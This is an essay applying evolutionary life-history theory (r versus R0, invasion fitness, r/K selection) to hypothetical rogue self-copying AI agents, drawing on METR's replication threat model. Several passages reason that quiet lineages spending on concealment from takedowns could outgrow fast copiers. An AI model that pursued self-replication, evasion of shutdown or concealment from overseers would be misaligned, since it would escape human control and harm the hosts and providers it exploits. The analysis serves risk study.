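# Life-history tradeoffs and the meaning of fitness for self-copying AI agents

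## What self-copying agents spend, and two predictions about them

Life-history theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms divide limited time and energy between growing, staying alive and reproducing, and why different species divide them differently. Biologists developed it for animals and plants, but some writers on AI safety have begun to borrow from it because they worry about AI agents that copy themselves without human control. These agents face a similar problem because they have to pay for every copy.

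An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) connected to tools that let it act, for instance by running code or browsing the web. A self-copying agent uses those tools to start another running instance of itself. A copy is one running instance that can act and make further instances, and a lineage is a copy together with all its descendants. The lineage that copies fastest may not outcompete the others. Among organisms, the fastest breeders often don't, because they may die young or leave offspring too weak to survive.

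### Weight copying and text-file copying

What an agent has to copy depends on where its model runs. In weight copying, the agent transfers the model's parameter files, the billions of numbers that training produced, to another machine and runs the model there. In text-file copying, it transfers only the few small files that set out its character, instructions and memories, while the model keeps running on somebody else's servers.

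The pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2026), in *Personality Self-Replicators*, set out the text-file case in a March post on the forum LessWrong, and credits RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, with describing it earlier. The prompt for the post was OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents that drew intense interest from late January 2026. The files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another come to about 50 kilobytes, and anyone can download the rest of the software. For comparison, eggsyntax takes a model of 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, which comes to a terabyte. On a slow home connection the gap looks like this:

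| What the agent sends | Size | Upload time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Files that define one OpenClaw agent | 50 KB | 0.04 seconds |
| The same files with notes and history | 1 MB | about 1 second |
| A model of 9 billion parameters | 18 GB | 4 hours |
| A model of 500 billion parameters | 1 TB | about 9 days |

The transfer takes nine days mainly because home broadband is slow. A data-centre line of 10 gigabits per second would carry the same terabyte in under 15 minutes. The difference in hardware is more lasting. Whoever copies the weights also needs a machine big enough to run them, while a text-file agent needs only a cheap server and an account with a model provider. However, the text-file agent depends on its host, its model provider and whoever handles its money, and any of them can cut it off.

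The contrast is less clear for small models. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at the AI company Anthropic with models small enough for household devices such as Android TV boxes. They think such models may be months away from copying their own weights between devices. They expect the resulting population to be hard to shut down, because it would have no central point to switch off, but to grow slowly, doubling over days. The slow growth would result from the devices and the work of spreading between them, not from selection, so it would be little evidence of what selection would favor. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, covered Anthropic's warning for the technology site Engadget and judged the threat "less novel than it seems".

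### The rogue replication scenario

The worry itself is older than OpenClaw. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, wrote for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to do all of the following without help:

- make money, by freelance work or by crime;
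- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

The definition does not require the agent to steal its own weights from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left out this requirement on purpose, because someone else might leak or steal the weights first. Their 2023 agents fell far short of meeting the definition.

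METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with its Rogue Replication Threat Model, and "rogue replication" is now a common name for the scenario. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one agent or a small group gaining the ability to copy itself, secure computing power and evade shutdown, which results in a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task and operates without anyone's authorization. The scenario remains hypothetical. A fictional timeline based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form, had such populations spreading from mid-2026, but in October of that year Zhou and Freeman were still writing about what might soon be possible. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) finds that an agent acting on its own initiative faces additional barriers compared with a self-spreading agent that a person deliberately releases.

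Kinniment and colleagues write that escaped copies could spend their money and resources on increasing their numbers, speeding up their computations, fine-tuning themselves, building better supporting software or training more capable successors. They describe these as things a large population might do. A single copy on a limited income would have to choose among them, since money spent on faster computation cannot also buy another copy, and this tradeoff makes the scenario a matter for life-history theory. Survival belongs on the list too, since Anthropic's version of the definition, as *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes it, includes "surviving autonomously in the absence of human intervention".

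### A monthly budget

In biology, an organism's life history is how it divides its resources between survival, growth and reproduction, and when it does each. A tradeoff occurs when more of one means less of another. A sockeye salmon stops feeding when it leaves the sea, uses up its reserves on the swim upriver and on eggs or sperm, spawns once and dies within weeks. If it saved enough energy to survive the winter, it would have less to put into this year's eggs. Some Atlantic salmon do survive spawning and return to breed again.

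A copy of an AI agent needs four main things: computing power, money, access (accounts, credentials, a provider willing to serve it) and time. For simplicity, suppose computing budget is measured in credits, and a copy earns 10 credits a month and spends 6 on running, leaving 4 to spare. The numbers are invented to illustrate a real constraint: a credit spent on a new copy cannot also go to survival, reserves or concealment.

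If the copy saves its surplus for three months, it will have 12 credits, enough to run for two months with no income. A copy that had spent those 12 credits on offspring would stop running the first time its income didn't cover its costs, though its offspring might survive.

The same arithmetic applies to copying by text file, however small the files, because the new copy must pay for its thinking from its first day. If it needs a month before it earns anything, its parent must hand over at least 6 credits, which is a month and a half of surplus. A reader with his own OpenClaw agent raised a related objection under eggsyntax's post, saying that an effective agent in March 2026 needed a frontier model with a long memory for context, and that those were expensive to run. Eggsyntax answers part of this by pointing to free hosting and to early experiments in which agents earn money to cover their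 own running costs, but concedes that many of the experiments fail and that hype makes the successes hard to judge. Prices will change, but a fall in running costs frees credits for every use at once and does not settle how a lineage should divide them.

### What selection needs

Natural selection can occur without genes. It requires that the members of a population vary, that offspring resemble their parents in the traits that matter, and that different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. The usual statement of these conditions comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, and *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophical paper on AI and evolution by Boudry and Friederich, quotes his 1970 version.

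Self-copying agents could meet these conditions. A text-file agent varies as soon as it appends a line to its own defining files, and its copies inherit the line. But agents could also fail to meet them, because digital copying can be close to perfect. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because nothing supplies new variants. Both predictions below, and every later claim about which lineages would win, assume all three conditions. Nothing here is an argument that a real population would meet them.

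A text-file lineage passes only its files from parent to copy. The model its agents run on belongs to a company, which trains and replaces it for its own reasons, so Eggsyntax expects selection to improve these agents only within limits set by the underlying models. A weight-copying lineage copies its model too, so changes to the weights can be inherited.

### Fast copiers or quiet ones

One prediction is that selection will produce agents that prioritize copying themselves. A commenter on eggsyntax's post puts this most plainly, expecting text-file agents to be "very r-selected", biologists' shorthand for organisms shaped to multiply quickly. The commenter thinks that as soon as some niche can support a few of these agents, they will fill it and neighbouring niches to capacity.

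When asked why, the commenter said that copying takes few resources and that present-day agents are bad at keeping what they own. Suppose a parent has one unit of the cryptocurrency ether to give away, enough by the commenter's estimate for about 500 million tokens (the fragments of text in which model use is priced). It could give everything to one offspring, or enough for 5 million tokens to each of a hundred, which is probably still enough for a start. If it has a hundred offspring and a thief empties one wallet, the other ninety-nine can carry on.

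The commenter says this holds only if the trick that emptied one wallet doesn't work on the others. Copies from one parent share its files and usually its model, so a trick that fools one has a good chance of fooling its siblings. Having a hundred offspring therefore protects against separate accidents much better than against a shared weakness. Eggsyntax replied that slower, longer-lived types might also find a place, perhaps later, but claimed no developed intuitions about reproductive strategies.

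Dan Hendrycks is the best-known name on this side, though he fits it only loosely. In a 2023 paper, as Boudry and Friederich reconstruct it, he argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and that selection will therefore favour selfish systems with drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. This argument covers what AI systems will pursue but leaves open how fast they will copy. If an agent has 4 spare credits, any it hoards or spends on self-preservation are unavailable for copying, so a thoroughly selfish lineage in Hendrycks's sense might copy quite slowly.

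The rival prediction is that slow, sparing, hard-to-notice lineages win. In *Darwin's LLMs*, an essay on natural selection among language models, Turtel lists stealth first among the traits that selection would favour in escaped AIs. Such systems might limit their consumption and replicate slowly to avoid setting off an investigation. Turtel also compares AI to parasites, which evolution selects against when they wipe out their hosts. On this argument, while AI still depends on people, its best course is to lie low and encourage them to build more computers.

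These arguments are separate, and one may hold even if the other fails. A lineage that spends resources on staying unnoticed keeps most of the benefit, whereas sparing the host benefits every lineage living on it, including those that exploit it heavily.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, takes a position between the two camps. It predicts that copies will displace the rest if they better evade detection, earn money more efficiently or resist interference, but it does not list copying speed among these advantages.

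Turtel shares the premise behind the fast-copying prediction, writing that a model with traits that cause more copies to be made will tend to become more common. He expects slowness to spread because slow lineages would end up with more copies under surveillance. He and the commenter disagree about the environment, which the commenter pictures as having empty niches and scattered accidents, while Turtel pictures investigators who notice heavy use.

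Whether a lineage grows faster by spending more on copying or on staying unnoticed depends on how much concealment reduces its losses. Suppose that each copy has a surplus of 4 credits a month and that a new copy costs 8 credits in total. A fast lineage spends its whole surplus on copying, so each copy makes half a new one per month on average. But it is conspicuous, and it loses 40% of its copies each month to takedowns and closed accounts. A quiet lineage spends 1.6 credits on copying and 2.4 on staying unnoticed, so each copy makes a fifth of a new one per month, and the lineage loses only 5%. The fast lineage then grows by 10% a month and the quiet one by 15%. After two years, one founder has about 10 living descendants in the fast lineage and about 29 in the quiet one. If the fast lineage lost 30% a month instead of 40%, it would grow by 20% a month and overtake the quiet one. Nobody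 has measured how much spending on concealment reduces an AI agent's losses, so this example doesn't show which strategy is better in practice.

### Whether the comparison with wild selection holds

Boudry and Friederich doubt that any of this describes AI as people develop it now. They compare AI to domestic animals. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and many breeds are docile because aggressive dogs left fewer offspring. That process meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as selection in the wild does, yet it produces nearly the opposite of selfishness. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to build on, release or drop. Boudry and Friederich do not conclude that domesticated AI is safe, because they think the outcome depends on what the selector wants. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select for lethal AI systems.

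The objection is much weaker for rogue replication, as they acknowledge. Their test of domestication is control over reproduction, so AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would have gone "feral". If these systems also had a source of variation, blind natural selection could take hold. They agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous.

Two of their doubts remain even then. Lineages of software can borrow from one another, and the more they do, the less sense it makes to ask which lineage is winning. Eggsyntax likewise expects text-file agents to split and merge freely. Boudry and Friederich also think it possible, perhaps even plausible, that AI systems with a good understanding of their own situation would plan their own evolution, choosing which features to keep or drop. Unlike a salmon, which cannot check its reserves and decide to skip a season, an agent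 that can read its own balance might change its rate of copying within a day, with no selection involved.

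## Theory: what fitness measures, and whether selection maximises it

Counting living descendants after two years was enough to compare the fast lineage with the quiet one, because both grew steadily and never ran short of room. In most cases, though, the number of copies doesn't measure fitness, the quantity biologists use to predict which variant will spread. The number depends on the date of the count and on luck, since one fire in a data centre could halve a promising lineage. Also, if "fitter" just meant "left more copies", the fittest lineages would leave more copies by definition, and we couldn't use the statement to predict anything. Biologists therefore work with the expected number and timing of offspring for an organism of a given type.

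A lineage whose copies each leave fewer offspring can still grow faster if they reproduce earlier. Suppose that each copy in one lineage makes 3 new copies at the end of its first month and then stops running, while each copy in another lineage makes 8 at the end of its second month and then stops. In a year, the first lineage multiplies by 3 twelve times, which turns one founder into 531,441 copies, while the second multiplies by 8 only six times and reaches 262,144.

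### Growth rate and lifetime copies

The growth rate, r, takes timing into account. It is the solution of the Euler–Lotka equation, which carries the names of the mathematicians Leonhard Euler and Alfred Lotka:

1 = l(1)m(1)e^(−r) + l(2)m(2)e^(−2r) + l(3)m(3)e^(−3r) + …

Here l(x) is the chance that a copy is still running at the age of x months, and m(x) is the average number of new copies it makes at that age if it is still running. The factor e^(−rx) discounts later offspring because, in a growing lineage, a copy that arrives later joins a larger population and makes up a smaller share of it. The growth rate r is the value at which a copy's expected offspring, discounted this way, add up to one. Solving 3e^(−r) = 1 gives the early lineage an r of 1.10 a month, and solving 8e^(−2r) = 1 gives the waiting lineage an r of 1.04.

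Lifetime copies, R0, come from the same sum without the discount:

R0 = l(1)m(1) + l(2)m(2) + l(3)m(3) + …

R0 is 3 for the early lineage and 8 for the waiting one. In a constant environment, r is above zero exactly when R0 is above one, so either measure can be used to tell whether a lineage grows. But the two measures can rank lineages differently, as they do here.

### A copier that draws attention

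The same disagreement appears when copying is risky. In an invented example, a copy makes new copies at a steady rate of b a month, and its activity draws attention, so takedowns, patches and revoked accounts remove it at a rate of 0.02 + 0.5b² a month. The 0.02 is the risk to a copy that never reproduces, and the squared term means that doubling the copying rate quadruples the added risk.

With constant rates, the Euler–Lotka equation reduces to r = b minus the removal rate. A copy's average lifetime in months is 1 divided by the monthly removal rate, so R0 is b divided by the removal rate.

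| New copies a month (b) | Removal rate | Growth rate (r) | Lifetime copies (R0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.355 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.145 | 0.355 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.02 | −0.02 | 0.99 |

The growth rate, r, peaks at b = 1, where a copy lasts just under two months on average and the lineage doubles about every six weeks. Lifetime copies, R0, peak at b = 0.2, where a copy lasts 25 months on average and the lineage takes more than four months to double. Starting from one copy with unlimited room, the fast lineage will have an average of about 317 living copies after a year and the slow one about 7. At b = 2 a lineage dies out even with unlimited room, so copying as fast as possible is not best by any measure here. But the rate that maximises r is five times the rate that maximises R0, and the table does not show which of them selection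 would favour.

### Fitness depends on who is already there

The answer depends on the environment, which includes other copies. *How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?* (Metz, Nisbet and Geritz, 1992) sets out a measure that takes them into account, now known as invasion fitness. To find it, one lets the established population run until it shows no further trend, whether its size is steady or keeps fluctuating, and then introduces a variant so rare that it has no noticeable effect on conditions. The variant's invasion fitness is its long-run growth rate under those conditions, averaged over good and bad periods if they vary. The established type's own invasion fitness is always zero, because its population neither grows nor shrinks in the long run.

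In the visible-copier example, suppose the environment contains only slow copiers (b = 0.2) and crowding adds the same removal rate to every copy. Their numbers rise until the added rate reaches 0.16, which cancels their growth. A fast copier (b = 1) that appears among them has an invasion fitness of 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32 and will tend to spread. If fast copiers already fill the environment, the added rate is 0.48, and the same newcomer has an invasion fitness of zero.

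A positive invasion fitness does not guarantee success. A single fast copier arriving among slow ones makes one copy a month on average and faces a total removal rate of 0.68 a month, so by a standard result on random births and deaths, its lineage has a 68% chance of dying out early. Invasion fitness describes what happens to lineages that survive this stage. A successful invader may still die out later. *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (Diekmann, 2004) describes a model in which an annual species has alternating good and bad years. A two-year species invades by hitting only the good years. Once it becomes common enough, it reverses the pattern, so it hits only the bad years and dies out.

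The theory was developed for organisms that pass on their traits intact. *Fitness* (Metz 2006) includes clonal reproduction among the conditions for a general definition of invasion fitness, and *Adaptive Dynamics* (Metz 2012) adds that the wider framework mostly assumes rare mutations of small effect. Software copying is closer to clonal reproduction than the reproduction of birds or salmon is. But agents would not be clonal if they took files from other lineages, as eggsyntax expects text-file agents to do, and mutations would not be rare in agents that kept rewriting their own instructions. The calculations here suit lineages that copy themselves faithfully and change only occasionally.

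### How crowding decides between r and R0

Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, studied populations of a single type that had settled at a steady size. They looked for the evolutionarily stable life history, meaning one that no rare variant can invade once it is established. Depending on how population size affects birth, survival or success in establishing copies (density dependence), the stable life history is the one with the highest r, the highest R0 or the best score on some other measure.

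When crowding adds the same removal rate to every copy, selection maximises r. This might happen if a large total population of agents provoked broad takedowns that hit every lineage equally. Crowding then subtracts the same amount from every type's growth rate, so the types rank in the same order as in an empty environment. Once fast copiers are established and the added rate is 0.48, a slow copier has an invasion fitness of 0.16 − 0.48 = −0.32 and dies out. Metz and his co-authors showed in 1992 that the result also holds when rare catastrophes remove the copies, as long as they cut every type's survival by the same proportion.

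When crowding instead reduces every copy's success in establishing new copies by the same factor, selection maximises R0. This might happen if servers and accounts were so scarce that most new copies found nowhere to run. Suppose b now counts copying attempts, and failed attempts draw as much attention as successful ones. A population of slow copiers holds steady when one attempt in five succeeds, because each copier makes five attempts in its lifetime. A fast copier that enters this population establishes 0.2 copies a month and has a removal rate of 0.52, so its invasion fitness is −0.32. A population of fast copiers holds steady when 52% of attempts succeed. A slow copier that enters this population establishes 0.104 copies a month and has a removal rate of 0.04, so it can invade.

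The example also shows how evolution can maximise R0, as textbooks describe, even though R0 must equal one in any steady population, where each individual exactly replaces itself. Selection maximises the R0 a copy would have in an empty environment, which is 5 for the slow copiers. Crowding reduces their actual R0 to 5 × 0.2, or 1.

Crowding can also act in both ways at once. If it halves the success of every attempt and adds 0.105 to everyone's removal rate, the copying rate that no variant can beat is 0.5, which maximises neither r nor R0. Diekmann observes that population biologists often don't know how density dependence acts, and he calls their hope for results that hold regardless an illusion. In his view, choosing a fitness measure without examining the crowding ignores the problem. Even less is known about self-copying agents, because there is no established population in which anyone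 could measure crowding.

While there is plenty of room, the lineage with the highest r pulls ahead, whatever effect crowding has later. This gives some support to the commenter on eggsyntax's post who expected fast copying, since the prediction was about agents filling empty niches. However, selection then favours the copying rate that gives the highest r, and in the visible-copier example that is half the copying rate at which a lineage destroys itself.

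### When selection maximises anything

In both results, the winner is the type that can persist in the worst environment. Fast copiers win under added removal because they can withstand more of it than any other type, up to 0.48 a month. Slow copiers win when establishment is difficult because they can persist at the lowest success rate, 20%.

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, proved that this is how it works whenever selection maximises anything at all. Their exact condition is that it must be possible to give each type a single score, ψ, and each environment a single score, φ, so that

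a type grows when ψ + φ is above zero, and shrinks when ψ + φ is below zero.

An environment's score measures its quality, a type's score measures its ability to cope, and only the sign of their sum matters. The condition only has to hold in environments that the competing types can produce, so the ranking may fail in others.

If the condition holds, selection maximises the score. An established type with a score of 3 must have driven the environment down to −3, because it would still be growing in any better conditions. A variant with a score of 4 can grow at −3, and as it spreads it drives the environment down to −4, where the old type shrinks. Each successful invader therefore copes better than the type it replaces and makes the environment worse by the same amount. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimisation principle. They also proved the less obvious converse, that if selection maximises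 some fixed quantity whatever variants are available, the condition must hold.

Ecologists have long known a special case of this, the R* rule. R* is the lowest level of a limiting resource at which a type can maintain its numbers. When a single resource limits all the competitors and the system reaches a steady state, the type with the lowest R* displaces the rest. David Tilman named R* in 1982, although others had the idea earlier.

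Suppose that copies compete for the same paid work, so income per copy falls as their numbers rise. The established type breaks even on 6 credits a month and grows by 10% a month for each credit above that. A new variant breaks even on 5 credits but grows by only 5% a month for each credit above that. At an income of 10 credits, the established type grows by 40% a month and the variant by 25%. But the established type's growth pushes income down to 6 credits, where it stops growing and the variant still grows by 5% a month. The variant keeps spreading until income reaches 5 credits. By then the established type is shrinking by 10% a month, so the variant replaces it despite having grown more slowly when income was high.

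Diekmann gives the same argument for microbes in a chemostat, a vessel that receives fresh nutrients and loses fluid at a constant rate. If a microbe can improve its uptake of a nutrient or its conversion of that nutrient into offspring, but not both, selection leads to the combination that leaves the least nutrient in the vessel. But Metz and colleagues warn that the rule can fail when populations with an internal structure, such as juveniles and adults, make the resource level oscillate. A single number then no longer describes the environment, and a type that can persist at a low average resource level may do badly when the level fluctuates.

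They think such principles are rare in nature and common in published models only because people build models that way. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) likewise report that several works have shown that evolution rarely optimises. They add that, to their knowledge, Mylius and Diekmann were the first to show how optimisation depends on crowding.

### Cycles, coexistence and collapse

Metz and colleagues also offer a quick test for whether selection in a given model maximises anything. If it does, two types can't each invade the other, and if type B beats type A and type C beats B, then C must beat A.

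Cyclic dominance breaks the second requirement. Suppose that every copy has a surplus of 4 credits a month and that lineages come in three kinds. Raiders spend 2 credits on taking 3 from any copy without protection. Guarded copies spend 1 credit on protection, and plain copies spend nothing. Raiders cannot rob guarded copies or one another. Crowding removes copies of every kind at the same rate, so comparing what each has left for copying is enough to see who can invade:

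| Established type | Its surplus | Rare raider | Rare guarded copy | Rare plain copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 5 | 3 | – |
| Raider | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Guarded | 3 | 2 | – | 4 |

Raiders invade plain copies, guarded copies invade raiders, and plain copies invade guarded ones because protection is wasted once there are no raiders. In such a cycle, selection favours no strategy permanently, and no score can rank the three, since each would have to score higher than itself. Male side-blotched lizards in California follow a similar cycle. Orange-throated males take mates from blue-throated males, yellow-throated males sneak into the orange males' territories, and blue-throated males guard their mates well enough to keep yellow males away.

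Coexistence breaks the first requirement, because each type can invade the other. Diekmann analyses this with annual and two-year organisms, which correspond here to the early and waiting lineages. Suppose crowding among new copies keeps the total population steady, while a separate kind of crowding affects only copies in their second month, perhaps because older copies compete with one another for better-paid work. An early copier still makes 3 copies. A waiting copy makes 8 if it survives its second month, so waiting does better when more than three in eight survive. In a population of only early copiers, no copy reaches its second month, so the first waiting copies have no competition in that month and spread. In a population of only waiting copies, second-month survival may fall below three in eight, and then early copiers spread. The mixture settles where the two types do equally well.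 However, a single type that copied early some of the time and waited the rest could create the same conditions, so the model does not guarantee two distinct lineages.

Coexistence is possible because crowding now depends on two separate quantities, the number of new copies and the number of old ones. Kisdi and Geritz (2016) give the general rule that at most n types can coexist if n quantities describe how a population affects its own environment. An environment with many separate forms of crowding could therefore support both the fast copiers predicted by one argument and the quiet ones predicted by the other.

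Selection can also shrink the population it acts on. In Diekmann's deliberately crude model of cannibalism, the cannibal gains food, while every member of the population faces a higher risk of being eaten. A more cannibalistic type always invades and takes over, and each doubling of cannibalism halves the population. The winning type ends up with fewer living members than the type it replaced, which is another reason not to equate fitness with population size.

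In evolutionary suicide, selection drives the population extinct. In Diekmann's example, devised by the mathematician Kalle Parvinen, consumers feed on a living resource that cannot recover once it falls below a threshold. Consumers that attack the resource more effectively always outcompete the others, so attack rates keep rising. The two populations are steady at first, but at higher attack rates they begin to fluctuate, and the swings widen until one takes the resource below its threshold. The resource then dies out and the consumers starve. Agents running on a provider's free accounts would face a similar risk if the provider ended the offer once abuse passed a certain level.

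This collapse can happen even when the optimisation condition holds. In Parvinen's example, a higher attack rate is an advantage in every environment, so selection maximises a fixed quantity, and maximising it destroys the population. The result weakens Turtel's comparison with parasites, at least the version in which evolution acts against lineages that wipe out their hosts. In this model, nothing acts against the consumers with the highest attack rates until the resource is gone, and by then they have already outcompeted the others.

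### Fisher's theorem and organisms as maximisers

Selection does not always improve fitness. A population's average fitness can fall, as it does in any population heading for extinction by the route just described. People who believe otherwise often cite the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. On the older reading of the theorem, which is false as a general claim, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the inherited variation in fitness, and so can never fall.

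Under the newer reading, the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes directly from selection shifting gene frequencies, with the environment and each gene's effects held constant. In a population of half fast and half slow visible copiers, the average growth rate before crowding is 0.32 and the variance is 0.0256. Selection is then raising the average by 0.0256 a month at that moment, as fast copiers become a larger share. If crowding removes copies at random, just quickly enough to keep the total constant, the removal rate from crowding must rise by the same 0.0256 a month. The average growth rate after crowding therefore stays at zero, even though the theorem holds throughout.

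In a critical survey, Birch (2015) accepts that the theorem, on the newer reading, is exactly true for any evolving population that meets minimal assumptions. But he argues that it does not establish a biologically significant maximisation principle, because it leaves out changes that can cancel the gain in mean fitness.

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify the language of maximisation in another way. Many biologists who study behaviour reason as though an animal were choosing the best available strategy, and they often predict its behaviour well. In his Formal Darwinism project, Grafen aims to show why that works by proving links between changes in gene frequencies and the solutions of an optimisation problem in which the organism chooses. If the links hold, this way of reasoning has a mathematical basis. As Grafen first set them out, however, they did not cover cases in which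 a type's success depends on how common it is, as it does for the raiders and the waiting copies. Birch concludes that this project, too, falls short of a significant maximisation principle, and suggests that looking for universal principles of this sort may be a mistake.

*Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) offers a more modest defence of optimality models, arguing that they still have a role in population biology whether or not selection generally produces optimal organisms. Such a model can show what a trait would have to achieve to spread under stated conditions. Benton and Grant (2000), in *Evolutionary fitness in ecology*, note that each common measure of fitness makes its own assumptions and so suits only some circumstances, and that many studies recommend testing whether a variant can invade instead of choosing a measure in advance. For example, modelling a self-copying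 agent as maximising its lifetime number of copies assumes that crowding affects the establishment of new copies but not the removal of existing ones.

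## Theory: crowding, frugality and restraint

The logistic equation is the simplest standard model of a population that runs out of room. The ecologist Eric Pianka, in *Population Growth and Regulation*, gives it as

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of copies, dN/dt is how fast that number changes, r is the growth rate in an empty environment, and K is the carrying capacity, the population size at which births equal deaths. Dividing by N gives the growth rate per copy, r(1 − N/K), which falls linearly from r to zero as N rises from zero to K. A population that starts small grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at K.

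Pianka lists three assumptions behind the equation: that each new individual slows growth by the same amount, that r and K never change, and that the slowdown is immediate. The reindeer on Saint Paul Island, off Alaska, are an example of what can happen when the slowdown comes late. People brought 25 reindeer to the island in 1911, and by 1938 the herd had passed 2,000 and badly overgrazed the lichens it lived on. In 1950 only eight could be found. Agents living on savings could overshoot in a similar way, because they could keep copying themselves for some time after their income stopped covering their costs.

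### The rise and fall of r- and K-selection

The ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson built a theory of selection on the equation's two constants in their 1967 book on island biogeography. Reznick, Bryant and Bashey (2002) recount in *r- and K-Selection Revisited* that the theory began with an imagined island. The first colonists find abundant resources, so selection favours those that turn resources into offspring quickly (r-selection). Once the island is full, selection favours those that use scarce resources efficiently (K-selection). MacArthur and Wilson's predictions about how organisms would evolve took up a single paragraph.

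Pianka turned that paragraph into a table, which he drew up for an elementary biology class and published in 1970. He listed rapid development, early reproduction, small bodies, a single bout of breeding and a short life under r-selection, and their opposites under K-selection. Biologists spent the next decade sorting species along this scale, but according to Reznick and colleagues, a proposal to test the theory would have looked archaic and naïve by the early 1980s.

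One reason was that people used the scheme in place of measurements. In a 1976 comparison of two lizard species, the researcher classed one as r-selected because it matured earlier and laid more clutches. He then used that label to predict its food supply and fat reserves. Most of the predictions held, but he had examined the food supply only superficially, nobody knew whether either population was crowded, and he had not considered whether predators could have produced the same differences.

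In *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*, Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018) argue that Pianka's table was also wrong to assign K-selection the opposite traits to r-selection. They accept his list for r-selection, because early breeding and rapid development do raise r in the Euler–Lotka equation. But organisms in a stable, crowded population can also evolve to breed early and die young if mortality is high and crowding affects juveniles or fertility. K-selected species can therefore be large or small, long-lived or short-lived.

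K itself caused further trouble. Green (1979), in *A Note on K-Selection*, quotes an objection that the biologist Stephen Stearns had raised two years earlier. One can calculate r from the ages at which organisms breed and die, but one cannot realistically calculate K that way, so the two share no "common currency". *Zombie ideas in ecology* (2011), a post on the blog of the journal *Oikos*, adds that the logistic equation can equally well be written as

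dN/dt = rN − αN²

where α is the amount by which each additional individual lowers everyone's growth rate. K is then just r divided by α. If selection raised r and left K alone, α would have to rise too, so each individual would do more harm to the others' growth. Few people have that in mind when they call a weed r-selected. The logistic equation also leaves open whether crowding reduces births or increases deaths, which, as Mylius and Diekmann showed, can decide which life history wins.

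The idea of density-dependent selection, that different traits succeed in sparse and crowded populations, survived. Reznick and colleagues credit MacArthur and Wilson with getting this right, and fruit flies bred in crowded conditions did evolve to compete better, though they did not evolve the slow life histories in Pianka's table. *Contrasting patterns of density-dependent selection at different life stages*, a 2020 paper, describes selection in large, established populations as reducing the harm that individuals suffer from competition.

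Green suggested asking whether a population is growing or stable, instead of placing it on a scale from r to K. Suppose each copy makes 0.5 copying attempts a month and has a 10% monthly risk of removal. If a fifth of the attempts succeed, the population is stable, and making 0.01 more attempts a month would add a fifth as much growth as cutting the monthly removal risk by 0.01. If two-fifths succeed, the population grows, and the same extra attempts would add two-fifths as much growth as the cut in risk. Extra copying attempts are therefore worth twice as much, relative to survival, in the growing population, although a small improvement in survival is worth more in both cases.

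This history affects how to read the comment on eggsyntax's post that text-file agents would be "very r-selected". If the comment is a claim about conditions, it means that such agents would usually have plenty of room. It doesn't imply that they would be short-lived or careless with what they own. A population of short-lived, fast-copying agents also wouldn't show that there was room to spare, since heavy removal could produce the same kind of population.

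### A fast copier against a frugal one

A model with just two lineages can show density-dependent selection. Suppose that growth per copy in each lineage is r(1 − N/K) a month, where N is the total number of copies in both lineages. The fast lineage has r = 1 and K = 100, and the frugal lineage has r = 0.3 and K = 130.

| Total copies (N) | Monthly growth per fast copy | Monthly growth per frugal copy |
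|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 130 | −0.30 | 0 |

The fast lineage grows faster until N reaches 91, and the frugal lineage grows faster after that. A population of fast copiers settles at 100, where a rare frugal copy has an invasion fitness of 0.07 and can spread. A population of frugal copiers settles at 130, where a fast copy has an invasion fitness of −0.30 and its lineage dies out. The frugal lineage wins in a full environment because it can still grow in conditions too poor for the fast lineage, as in the R* rule.

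The frugal lineage takes a long time to win, though. If each lineage starts with one copy and grows exactly as the equation predicts, the total passes 91 after about seven months. At ten months, about 94% of the copies are fast. The frugal lineage doesn't match the fast one in number until about month 44, and the fast one is down to its last copy at about month 70. Anyone who counted copies during the first year would conclude that fast copying had won. Eggsyntax's guess that slower types might come later fits this sequence, although the dates depend entirely on the invented numbers.

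Boyce (1979), in *Seasonality and Patterns of Natural Selection for Life Histories*, states as a general rule that if the growth lines of two types cross, the type with the higher r does better at low density and the type with the higher K does better at high density. If the lines don't cross at any density where the population can sustain itself, one type wins at all those densities. A lineage that copied faster and also needed fewer resources would face no tradeoff, at least in this model.

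Boyce also gives reasons to be cautious about the model. The model's straight line did not come from observations, and several authors had suggested a curve would be more realistic. Crowding can act through predators, competition or emigration, and adapting to more predators is very different from adapting to less food. Earlier models had treated the seasons only as a cause of death, although seasons also change the food supply.

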